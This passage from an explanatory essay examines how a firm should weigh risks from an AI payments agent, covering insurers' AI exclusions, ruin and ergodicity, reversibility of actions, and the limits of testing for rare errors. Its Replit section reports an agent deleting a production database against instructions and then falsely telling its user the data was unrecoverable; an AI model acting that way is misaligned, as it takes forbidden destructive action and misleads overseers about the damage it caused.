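In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies (PYMNTS, *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*). WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions but wanted the option (Tom's Hardware, *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*).

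Insurers can now use standard wording to exclude generative AI risks. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes policy forms for much of the American insurance industry, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. Jergler (2026) reports Verisk's description of them in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*.

| Form | What it removes from cover when generative AI is the cause |
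|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under products and completed-operations cover |

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer that files an exclusion need not add it to every policy. In *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, an AIG spokesman said, for instance, that the company adopts Verisk's forms automatically.

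Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon explains what insurers can cover in terms of correlation between losses. He told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not 1,000 or 10,000 simultaneous claims caused by a failure at an AI provider, as The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports. A thousand losses of $400 million would total $400 billion, while the whole cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion last year.

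These exclusions would probably make little difference to the payments firm, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and damage to other people, and the firm is losing its own money. It would be more likely to claim on a cyber policy, but most of those require a security event such as a break-in. An agent that misdirects payments using access the firm gave it may not count as a security event. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* describes this as one of the harder cases for insurers. The firm could have no cover even if its policy doesn't mention AI.

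### Pricing expected loss and accumulation separately

Trout and colleagues propose a way to insure AI agents that accounts for shared failures. An insurer would first estimate a customer's expected loss based on how the agent performs in tests and how much the customer uses it, adjusting for the system's design, its safeguards and the customer's industry. The insurer would then add a separate charge for accumulation, its exposure to one event that triggers many policies.

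In the example with 1,000 firms, the expected loss is $20,000 whether failures are independent or shared, but the charge for capital is about $1,100 if they are independent and $72,600 if they are shared. A customer who saw only the expected loss couldn't tell why a policy covering shared failures was so expensive.

Their main reason to worry about accumulation is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market for the models that businesses build on. One faulty update could reach thousands of policyholders. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed it a week later because many people found the model sycophantic. Trout and colleagues point out that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. That should help with an outage, but a firm won't switch to its backup if it hasn't noticed that payments are going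 to the wrong accounts. The backup may also make some of the same mistakes, given the correlations that Kim and colleagues measured between models.

The researchers also compare growth in AI incidents with growth in AI use. From 2023 to 2025, their index of incidents roughly doubled each year, while their index of use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, but the number of incidents still roughly quadrupled because use grew about twentyfold. The indices combine many kinds of incident and use, which is one reason they draw only tentative conclusions.

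The evidence cited for rising severity is a progression from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to suits over lost contracts and wrongful deaths in 2025 and 2026. This is weaker evidence of a heavier tail than it looks, because lawsuits show what plaintiffs claim rather than what courts award, and because the largest loss tends to grow as incidents become more common, even if the distribution of losses stays the same. With a tail exponent of 1.1, four times as many incidents would make the typical largest loss about 3.5 times as big.

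Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance services and maintains a safety standard that insurers could require. Several co-authors work for insurers and brokers. One co-author is Kalinich, so his warning and theirs are not independent evidence. Some people in the industry called the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). These commercial interests don't change the arithmetic of shared failures, but they are a reason to be more cautious about estimates of how likely such failures are and how much insurance would help.

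### Other reasons to exclude AI

Correlation may not be the main reason for the exclusions. WR Berkley's wording would exclude one chatbot's mistake at one company as well as a failure at a major AI provider. An insurer that worried only about shared failures could exclude those alone. Trout and colleagues recommend this for now, although they admit an insurer often can't tell whether a loss came from the underlying model or from the way a customer set it up.

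Legal uncertainty explains the broad wording better. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined incidents, lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings, and found that AI harms do not fit neatly into existing types of insurance. It also found that litigation was concentrated on intellectual property. An insurer might exclude AI because it doesn't know which policy a court will make it pay under, even if it expects the losses to be modest.

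Insurers also decline to cover some AI risks because they have few past claims from which to estimate a price, and many systems change before a useful record accumulates. But insurers have sometimes managed without much data. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers once estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000. The insurers employed engineers and inspected the plants.

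These explanations overlap with the problem of correlated losses. If a court extends liability for AI mistakes, claims can become more expensive for thousands of policyholders at once, even if their systems have nothing in common. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

### Insurers that do cover AI

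Some insurers have decided they can price at least part of the risk. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Armilla AI and AXA XL also sell policies for problems such as false outputs and models that perform worse than promised. Reuters found that most cyber insurers were clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. QBE, for example, still covers conventional cyber incidents that AI contributed to.

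A limit of $50 million is more than enough for the payments firm, which fails at a loss of $1.2 million, but much too small for the largest AI developers, some of which want billions of dollars of cover. The terms can also be narrow. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain. Taken literally, that exclusion could apply to almost any large language model.

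Writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the government should help build a stronger insurance market. He proposes four policy interventions so that insurance speeds up AI adoption instead of slowing it.

A lack of cover plausibly slows AI adoption, but the size of the effect is unclear. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, some 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over concerns about errors. Some might have done so even with insurance, because they didn't want the errors. Trout's company estimates that getting insurance right could be worth about $200 billion to the American economy over a decade. The company assumed, without measuring it, that insurance would change the country's score on an International Monetary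 Fund index of AI readiness, then scaled the Fund's growth forecast in proportion.

### What exclusions and premiums reveal about the risk

An exclusion shows that an insurer doesn't want to cover a risk under that policy at that premium. A company can't tell from it how likely a loss is or how large it would be. The insurer may fear a catastrophe, but it may equally be avoiding legal disputes or planning to sell the same cover separately. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects exclusions to create demand from companies that want to buy back the cover they have lost.

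Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers cover is "silent", meaning that it falls under policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers may never have estimated much of this risk, so the absence of an exclusion does not mean that they judged it to be small.

The firm can learn more by asking for a quote. If an insurer offers $1 million of cover for $30,000 a year, it presumably expects to pay out less than $30,000 a year on average. That implies a chance below 3% that the firm will lose the full $1 million in a year. This estimate depends on the insurer's judgment, and insurers sometimes underprice cover to win customers, as Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* The firm should therefore get several quotes and ask each insurer how much of the premium is for expected loss and how much is for accumulation (the risk of many customers claiming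 at once). It should also ask whether the policy would still pay if the same fault hit the insurer's other customers.

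## Accounting for losses that cannot be undone

A firm that multiplies error rate by a dollar cost is assuming that it can repair every loss and stay in business. Insurance can't guarantee this, because an insurer can only pay money. If the payments agent emails an employee's home address to the wrong people, no payout makes the address private again. A payout also comes too late if the firm goes out of business while the insurer is still reviewing its claim.

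### Large, irreversible and ruinous losses

A large loss is one that does a lot of damage. An irreversible loss is one that no later action or payment can restore. Ruin is a loss after which the person, firm or system can't continue. A loss can be large or irreversible without being both, though people often treat all three as the same thing.

| What the agent does | Large? | Irreversible? | Ruinous? |
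|---|---|---|---|
| Pays an honest supplier an extra $1 million, which the supplier returns within a week | Yes | No | No |
| Emails one employee's home address to a mailing list | No | Yes | No |
| Deletes the only copy of designs for a product that brings in a fifth of the firm's income | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misdirects $1.25 million, which the bank recovers after three months, when the firm has already failed | Yes | No | Yes |

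In the last row, the firm fails even though it recovers all the money. Whether the firm can undo a loss therefore matters less than whether it can do so in time.

Ruin also depends on how much the firm has already lost. A $200,000 loss that the firm could absorb in January would take it past its $1.2 million limit in November, after $1.1 million of other losses. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (2026) models ruin as a threshold at which growth stops for good. The harm to the owners from crossing that threshold depends on how much of their money they keep when the firm closes.

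A reviewer also has to specify who would be ruined. The firm cannot recover from failing, but its staff can find other jobs and its customers can buy elsewhere.

### One player and the average of many

An average over many firms can look good while most of the firms do badly. The physicist Ole Peters illustrates this with a coin bet in which a player stakes all her money on each toss. Heads multiplies her money by 1.5, and tails by 0.6.

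Each toss multiplies her money by an average of (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, an expected gain of 5%. But over a long game, she will get about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is √0.9, or about 0.95, per toss, so a typical player loses about 5% each time.

Two tosses show how both can be true. A player who starts with $100 ends with $225, $90, $90 or $36, each equally likely. The average is $110.25, but three of the four outcomes are losses. After 100 tosses, the average is about $13,150, but the median player has 52 cents and about 86% of players have lost money. More than half of the money belongs to the roughly 1 in 60,000 players who got at least 71 heads.

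A large enough group of players could collect the average by agreeing beforehand to share their winnings, but a single player can't, because she receives nothing from the luckier ways her own game could have gone.

The effect depends on staking everything each time. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) compare this game with one in which the stakes are fixed. If each toss wins $50 or loses $40, however much the player has, the average gain is $5 a toss, and after 100 tosses about 86% of players are ahead. The average is now a good guide to one player's result, as long as she has enough money to get through a losing streak. If she has only $100 and can't borrow, three tails at the start put her out of the game.

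Most of the payments firm's losses resemble the fixed-stakes game. A $500 error costs $500 whether the firm has had a good year or a bad one, and it barely affects what the firm can do next. The average is a reasonable guide for such errors, but not for a loss big enough to reduce the firm's later income or close it down.

The same problem can arise in reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train an AI system, usually to maximize their expected total. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, trained an agent to play Peters's game and let it choose what share of its money to stake. They then ran the trained agent 100 times, starting each run with 100 units of money and continuing for 1,000 tosses.

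| What the agent learned to maximize | Median final amount | Mean final amount |
|---|---|---|
| Expected money | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Expected logarithm of money | 5,645 | 15,883 |

The first agent did badly even on the average it was supposed to maximize, because 100 runs were too few to include the rare enormous wins. Over a million runs, its mean rose to about 48,000. The best stake for long-run growth is a quarter of the player's money, which yields about 0.6% a round. Engineers and gamblers call this way of choosing a stake the Kelly criterion, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly. The researchers, who include Peters, also give the more practical example of a self-driving car, which could have a high average score if half its journeys were very fast and the other half ended in a crash.

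### Repeated exposure to ruin

If the chance of ruin is q each year and the years are independent, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − q)^T. With a 1% yearly chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

| Chance of ruin each year | Survive 10 years | Survive 50 years | Survive 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 60% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
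| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

The payments agent makes a million payments a year, so if a single payment could ruin the firm, the risk per payment has to be extremely low. A 1% chance of ruin in a year corresponds to about 1 ruinous payment in 100 million. Rabanser and colleagues cite the Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An agent that made one ruinous error per billion payments would have a 0.1% chance of ruining the firm in a year.

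Ruin is not inevitable if the risk falls quickly enough. If the chance of ruin is 1% this year and halves every year after that, the yearly chances add up to only 2%, so the firm has about a 98% chance of never being ruined. A firm that keeps improving its safeguards could be in this position, but not if it also gives the agent more authority each year.

### Peters and his critics

Peters drew a much broader conclusion from the coin bet in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019). He argued that economists wrongly assume that expected values describe what happens to a person over time. He calls a quantity ergodic if its average over many parallel cases equals its average over one long run. In the coin bet, the player's money isn't ergodic, but its growth rate is. Peters proposed replacing expected utility theory with the rule that people should maximize the growth rate over time.

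In expected utility theory, a person assigns a utility to each amount of money, then chooses the option with the highest average utility. An extra dollar usually adds less utility the richer she already is, so she may turn down a bet that has a positive expected gain. Which bets she turns down depends on her preferences. Peters and Gell-Mann instead want to derive which bets she should take from the way gains and losses build up. In their approach, she should maximize the average change in her money if gains and losses add, and the average change in its logarithm if they multiply.

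Economists replied that expected utility already handles such bets. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) points out that the theory compares probability distributions over outcomes and assumes nothing about processes over time. A person can apply it to a one-time choice or to the distribution of her wealth after a thousand rounds. *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020), a statistics blog post, makes the related point that economists know a single bet differs from a series of 50 or 100.

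The coin bet supports them. Economists often measure dislike of risk by relative risk aversion, which is 0 for someone who cares only about expected money and 1 for someone with logarithmic utility. Anyone whose relative risk aversion is 0.5 or more would refuse to stake everything on even one toss. The usual value is about 2, so standard theory also predicts that most people would decline. Peters reports in his talk *Ergodicity Economics* that when he offers the bet to an audience, hardly anyone now wants to play.

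For some problems, maximizing growth and maximizing expected utility give the same answer. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, considers an investor who divides her money between a safe asset and a risky one. To maximize growth, she puts a share (μ − r)/σ² into the risky asset, where μ − r is its expected return above the safe rate and σ is its volatility. To maximize expected utility, she puts in (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ is her relative risk aversion, so the answers coincide when γ is 1. If the risky asset returns 5 percentage points more than the safe one and has a volatility of 20%, under the growth rule she would borrow to invest 125% of her wealth. An investor maximizing expected utility with a γ of 2 would invest half as much, so the growth rule is not always the more cautious one.

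Toda's harsher claim, that the approach is pseudoscience because it has produced few testable predictions, seems too strong, since a laboratory experiment has already compared the two theories. In that experiment, which Peters cites, Meder and colleagues had people choose between gambles whose gains and losses either added or multiplied. People were more cautious with the multiplicative gambles, as Peters predicts. But Doctor and colleagues object that the researchers limited final payments to between $0 and about $560, so the gambles were never fully additive or multiplicative. They also suggest that people may have been more cautious because multiplicative gambles are harder to work out.

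Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, described Peters's program as traditional growth maximization with a new philosophical justification, and argued that any general theory of decisions under uncertainty must include psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), including Peters, replied that Ford and Kay had misunderstood the theory and that it had predicted behavior in experiments better than expected utility theory had. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay maintained that their criticism was still unanswered.

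### How much weight a small chance of ruin deserves

Doctor and colleagues' best counterexample involves a very small chance of ruin. A person has $10,000 and must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides her money by 1,000 every round, so she is certain to end with less than a cent. Process B multiplies her money by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise wipes out practically all of it. With B, she has a 99.97% chance of ending with $10 million.

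Almost everyone would choose B, but the growth rule favors A. On a logarithmic scale, A loses 3 units a round. B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wipeout that loses 200,000 units, which averages to a loss of 20 units a round and far exceeds the gain of 1 unit in the other cases. If B could reduce her wealth to exactly zero, its average growth rate would be minus infinity, however unlikely that outcome was. A firm that applied the growth rule literally could never accept any chance of complete ruin, so it could hardly operate at all.

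A defender of Peters could answer that growth rates describe the long run, and three rounds are too few to count. Over 10,000 rounds of B, a player would have a 63% chance of being wiped out. Doctor and colleagues anticipate this objection and note that they can construct a similar example for any finite number of rounds by making the wipeout rarer and more severe.

The example is also a problem for some versions of expected utility. Someone with logarithmic utility would choose A too, as would someone with a constant relative risk aversion of 2, because in both cases utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. To prefer B, a person has to put some limit on how bad ruin can be, which again raises Weitzman's problem of where to set that limit.

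Kelly and the economist Paul Samuelson had a similar dispute decades earlier over whether a long-term investor should plan for the typical run of luck. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) shows mathematically why, over a long horizon, one or two proportions of good to bad years come to dominate the expected utility calculation, and these are usually not the typical ones. For someone who has to stake everything in Peters's game, the paper's principle gives the following results.

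| Relative risk aversion | Share of heads that dominates expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0 (cares only about expected money) | 71% |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 50% |
| 3 | 14% |

Only the person with logarithmic utility plans for what will almost certainly happen. The others plan for extraordinary luck or misfortune. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether people should do this, but they note that unrealistic fears of ruin can keep someone from becoming very rich.

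Both sides agree that ruin ends all later gains, and a firm can account for this without choosing between the theories. Suppose the firm faces no risk of ruin now, and delegation would raise its yearly profit but bring a 1% chance of ruin each year. If the firm considers each year separately, it needs only about 1% more profit to break even, since it loses that year's profit 1% of the time. But ruin also ends the profit from every later year, so over 50 years the firm can expect only about 39 profitable years instead of 50. Delegation then has to raise yearly profit by about 28% to break even.

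That calculation uses only expected money and does not discount future profits. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) reaches a similar but more general conclusion, that a decision-maker who only maximizes expected reward will still act as if losses matter more than gains when some losses lead to a failure it can't leave. The firm's usual mistake is therefore to enter the consequence of failing as $1.2 million, leaving out all the profits it would have earned afterwards.

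### The value of waiting

Irreversibility can also be a reason to wait, even when acting has a positive expected value. Two papers from 1974 established this in economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, called the same phenomenon the "irreversibility effect".

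Suppose the payments firm is considering whether to close its accounts department and rely on the agent entirely. It could not rebuild the department, because the clerks who know the suppliers would leave. In units of $10,000, closing it brings a gain of 10 with probability 0.6 and a loss of 12.5 with probability 0.4:

act now: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12.5 = +1

A firm that looked only at this figure would go ahead. But suppose it can run the agent alongside the clerks for six months, at a cost of 1, and find out which case holds. It then closes the department only if the news is good:

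wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = +5

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting now, because the firm avoids the loss of 12.5 in the bad case. This holds even if the firm isn't averse to risk, because the comparison uses only expected values. If the firm could reopen the department at no cost, the advantage would mostly disappear, because it could close the department today and reopen it later.

The result depends on what the firm learns while it waits. If the trial detects a share d of bad cases and never raises a false alarm, waiting yields 5 × d. Waiting costs 1, so the trial has to detect more than a fifth of bad cases to be better than acting now. A trial on routine invoices might not do that if the losses would come from unusual ones.

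Delay can also cause irreversible loss. Suppose the clerks are so far behind that there is a 10% chance a late payment will bankrupt the only supplier of an essential part during the six months. The bankruptcy would cost the firm 50, and closing the department now would prevent it. Waiting is then worth 5 − 0.1 × 50 = 0, which is less than acting now is worth. At these figures, an 8% chance of bankruptcy is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting.

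Governments have a similar problem with AI policy, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Waiting leaves AI systems unregulated, which is the opposite of caution for anyone worried about them. Anyone who cites irreversibility as a reason to delay should first check what else will become irreversible during the delay.

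### The Replit deletion

In the examples so far, it was clear from the start which losses the firm could undo. In practice, people may not know this even after the damage has happened. In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a company whose tools build software from plain-language requests, deleted a production database, meaning the live data an application was using. Rabanser and colleagues note that the agent did this despite instructions forbidding it.

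The agent then told its user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, that the data could not be recovered. That was false, and the database was later restored from an earlier state.

The deletion was reversible because the system around the agent had kept a way to restore the data, which no one could have known from the delete command alone. The same command would have permanently destroyed the data on a system with no backups, or on one where the agent could also delete the backups. If Lemkin had believed the agent and stopped looking, the data could have been lost permanently even though it was recoverable.

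An agent could just as easily make the opposite mistake and report that a backup exists when it doesn't. Language models can make confident statements about a system they haven't checked, so a firm should verify an agent's account of the damage it caused. It is safer to check whether backups exist before anything goes wrong, when a mistaken belief about them does no harm.

### Classifying actions by how they can be undone

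The firm can classify the agent's possible actions by whether it can undo each one, how long that takes and what it costs. It should start from what the agent's permissions allow, because an agent that only needs to read supplier records may also be able to delete them. The entries below are illustrative.

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | How fast | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule a payment for tomorrow | Yes, until the bank sends it | Minutes | Almost nothing |
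| Pay an honest supplier twice | Usually, if the supplier cooperates | Weeks | Staff time and lost interest |
| Replace a supplier's bank details | The record, yes, but perhaps not payments already sent | Minutes for the record | Up to everything paid in the meantime |
| Delete the payment history | Yes, if the backup works | Hours or days | Disruption and any work since the last backup |
| Pay a fraudster | Only if the bank freezes the money in time | Hours, if at all | Often the whole payment |
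| Send confidential prices to a competitor | No | Never | The whole loss |

For each type of action, the firm can then work through the following steps.

1. Write down exactly what it would have to restore, such as money, data, secrecy or a supplier's goodwill. An action may be reversible for one of these and not for another. The firm can recover a misdirected payment and still lose the supplier who was waiting for it.
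2. Identify who would have to act. A firm controls its own backups, but it can't make a bank or an angry supplier respond quickly.
3. Carry out the reversal on a test copy of the system, and record how long it takes and how often it works. Until someone has done this, the firm should classify the action as irreversible.
4. Add the time staff would need to notice the error to the time needed to reverse it. If the total is longer than the firm can survive without what it lost, the action is potentially ruinous, even if the firm would eventually get everything back.
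5. Repeat the estimate for many errors at once. Clerks who can recover 50 payments a week would need 50 weeks to recover 2,500, so an action that is easy to reverse once may be irreversible in bulk.

These measurements also give the firm a better figure for the consequence of an error. If a reversal succeeds with probability s, then:

expected cost of one error = cost of the attempt + harm per day × days until restored + (1 − s) × permanent loss

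Suppose restoring the payment history takes two days and $2,000 of staff time, disruption costs $5,000 a day, and losing the history permanently would cost $400,000. If the backup works 95% of the time, the expected cost is $2,000 for staff, $10,000 for disruption and $20,000 for the 5% chance of permanent loss, or $32,000 in total. If the backup works only 70% of the time, the expected cost is $132,000. The firm could therefore quadruple its expected loss by neglecting its backups, even though the agent's error rate stays the same.

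Multiplying error rate by consequence works for losses the firm can survive. For ruinous losses, the firm also has to account for the years of profit it would lose and how often it will take the risk.

Irreversible actions may be a small share of the total and still be numerous. Anthropic's autonomy study found that 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, the payments agent would take 8,000 irreversible actions among its million a year. The firm also needs to look at combinations of actions. A wrong change to a supplier's bank details can be corrected, but if the agent then pays the next invoice, the money may be gone.

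The classification is valid only for the system the firm tested. If someone gives the agent access to the backups, or the bank starts sending payments instantly instead of overnight, reversible actions may become irreversible. The firm should repeat the test after every such change, including changes made by its bank and software suppliers.

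## How much testing can show about rare, severe errors

So far, the firm has treated its error rate of 1 in 10,000 as known, but it has to get that figure from testing, which takes some effort. For ruinous errors, it needs to confirm a far lower rate, such as the 1 payment in 100 million that corresponds to a 1% yearly chance of ruin, and it has no practical way to do that by testing alone.

### The rule of three

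Suppose the firm tests the agent on n independent payments and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the firm can reject any p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest rate it can't reject is the one for which:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A run of 30,000 payments without an error supports an error rate of at most 1 in 10,000. Supporting a limit of 1 in a million takes 3 million error-free payments, which is three years of the agent's work, and a limit of 1 in 100 million takes 300 years.

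If the test finds errors, the bound rises.

| Errors found in n trials | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n |
| 3 | 7.8/n |

An agent also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. If its true error rate is 1 in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of making 30,000 payments without an error. To have a 90% chance, it needs a true rate of about 1 in 285,000.

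The bound holds only if whoever checks the results notices every error. If the checker notices only 60% of them, the bound becomes 3/(0.6 × n), so 30,000 payments with no errors noticed give a bound of 1 in 6,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. The bound also applies only to payments like those in the test, so the firm should draw the test payments at random from real use. Even then, it does not cover inputs that an attacker chooses. If a new version of the model might behave differently, the firm must restart the count.

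### Related test cases count for less

Few firms have 3 million real invoices for a test, so a tester may, for example, take 3,000 and make 1,000 versions of each by changing names, dates and amounts. If the agent misreads one version because of the layout, it will probably misread the other versions of that invoice too.

The bracket from the earlier variance formula gives a rough correction. With m versions of each invoice and a correlation r between errors on versions of the same one:

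effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

| Correlation between versions | Effective number of trials | Error rate that a clean test supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.01 | 273,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 29,700 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The firm can't estimate the correlation from a test with no errors. Unless it has other evidence, the cautious choice is to count each original invoice as one trial. Generating more versions may still uncover errors, but it does little to show that errors are rare.

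### Why engineers gave up on testing alone

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because regulators wanted failure rates of around one per billion hours for the most critical systems. By the rule of three, showing such a rate with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years.

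In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered two ways around this. The first is to track how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, then extrapolate, but they showed that this also requires too much testing. The second is N-version programming, which relies on separately written versions of a program failing independently. Knight and Leveson's experiment had already cast doubt on that independence, and confirming it at such low failure rates would take as much testing as the engineers were trying to avoid.

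Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how well a clean record predicts future performance. If an assessor starts with no strong opinion about the error rate, then after n clean trials, the chance that the next m will also be clean is about n/(n + m). A firm whose agent has just made a million payments without an error can therefore be only about 50% confident that the next million will be clean too.

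An assessor can gain confidence by combining testing with other kinds of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered the record of similar systems, the quality of the engineering, and models that calculate a system's reliability from its parts. They concluded that adding these to testing lets an assessor claim a lower failure rate than testing alone, but not one low enough for the most critical uses. In their view, engineers had to accept that nobody yet knew how to demonstrate such low rates for complex software, even though the software might achieve them.

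Some of this evidence is weaker for AI. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an engineer can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers, but can't easily divide a neural network into parts like these. Developers also replace models so often that a long operating record usually comes from an older version.

### What published reliability figures cover

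A firm might hope to use a published reliability figure instead of running its own test. One of the best-known is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, the horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Newer models have longer horizons.

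These success rates are far below the 99.99% that the payments agent needs for an error rate of 1 in 10,000. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, and a failure means that the model did not complete the task, not that it caused a loss.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple way to relate success rates to task length. If an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

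success rate = 0.5^(task length / 50% horizon)

With a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, this predicts 80% success on 93-minute tasks. METR's figure is 27 minutes, less than a third of that. One possible reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the model fails some short tasks that are hard for it.

The choice of curve matters much more at higher success rates. METR fits a logistic curve, in which the odds of success fall as a power of task length. The table compares Ord's model with a logistic curve that passes through both of METR's figures.

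| Success rate | Ord's constant-hazard model | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |
| 99.9% | 25 seconds | 0.13 seconds |

At 99.9% reliability, the two answers differ by a factor of nearly 200, and the second is shorter than any real task. METR's original set had about 170 tasks, so even a perfect score on independent tasks could not have shown a failure rate below about 1.8%. Neither curve is backed by data at 99.9%, so a firm that needs that level of reliability has to measure it on its own short tasks.

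### Searching for the rare cases

Researchers have tried to estimate probabilities too small to observe by random testing. In one method, importance sampling, they test the inputs most likely to cause an error and then correct the estimate for that selection.

Suppose 1 invoice in 100,000 has a handwritten change to the bank details. The agent gets 1% of those wrong and every other invoice right, so its overall error rate is 1 in 10 million. Random testing would almost certainly miss these errors. Instead, the firm tests 10,000 invoices, half of them with handwritten changes, and finds about 50 errors. Such invoices are 50,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so each error is counted as 1/50,000 of an error. The 50 errors then add up to 0.001, and dividing by 10,000 invoices gives the correct rate of 1 in 10 million. The method works well here because the firm already knew which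 kind of invoice to test.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tested whether a computer could find the inputs likely to produce rare outputs. They used three very small language models and chose words or word fragments that each model produced with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight types, such as strings of English words or Python code. They then limited each method for estimating those probabilities to 65,536 runs.

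Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the target output more likely. Two others extrapolated from how the model's internal numbers, known as activations, usually vary. The better of these two split each set of activations into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This produced 4.3 billion artificial cases from 65,536 real ones, but the estimate is reliable only if the two parts vary independently.

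Both searching methods did better than both extrapolating methods, and the simpler extrapolation was barely better than guessing one constant for every target. But many estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring formula can't handle, so the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A firm can't make that adjustment, because it would need to know the true probability it is trying to find.

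*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reused the same models and inputs with a scoring method that accepts zeros. Without the adjustment, the searching methods often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs. That is the most dangerous mistake for a firm, because a zero looks like proof of safety. The older extrapolation method avoided zeros but usually overestimated, most of all for the rarest outputs.

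They also introduced a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. A 1 in a million chance, for example, can be split into six stages that each have a 1 in 10 chance. The method starts with typical activations and keeps those closest to producing the target output. It then copies and varies them, and repeats the process until some produce the output. Multiplying together the shares that pass each stage gives the estimate.

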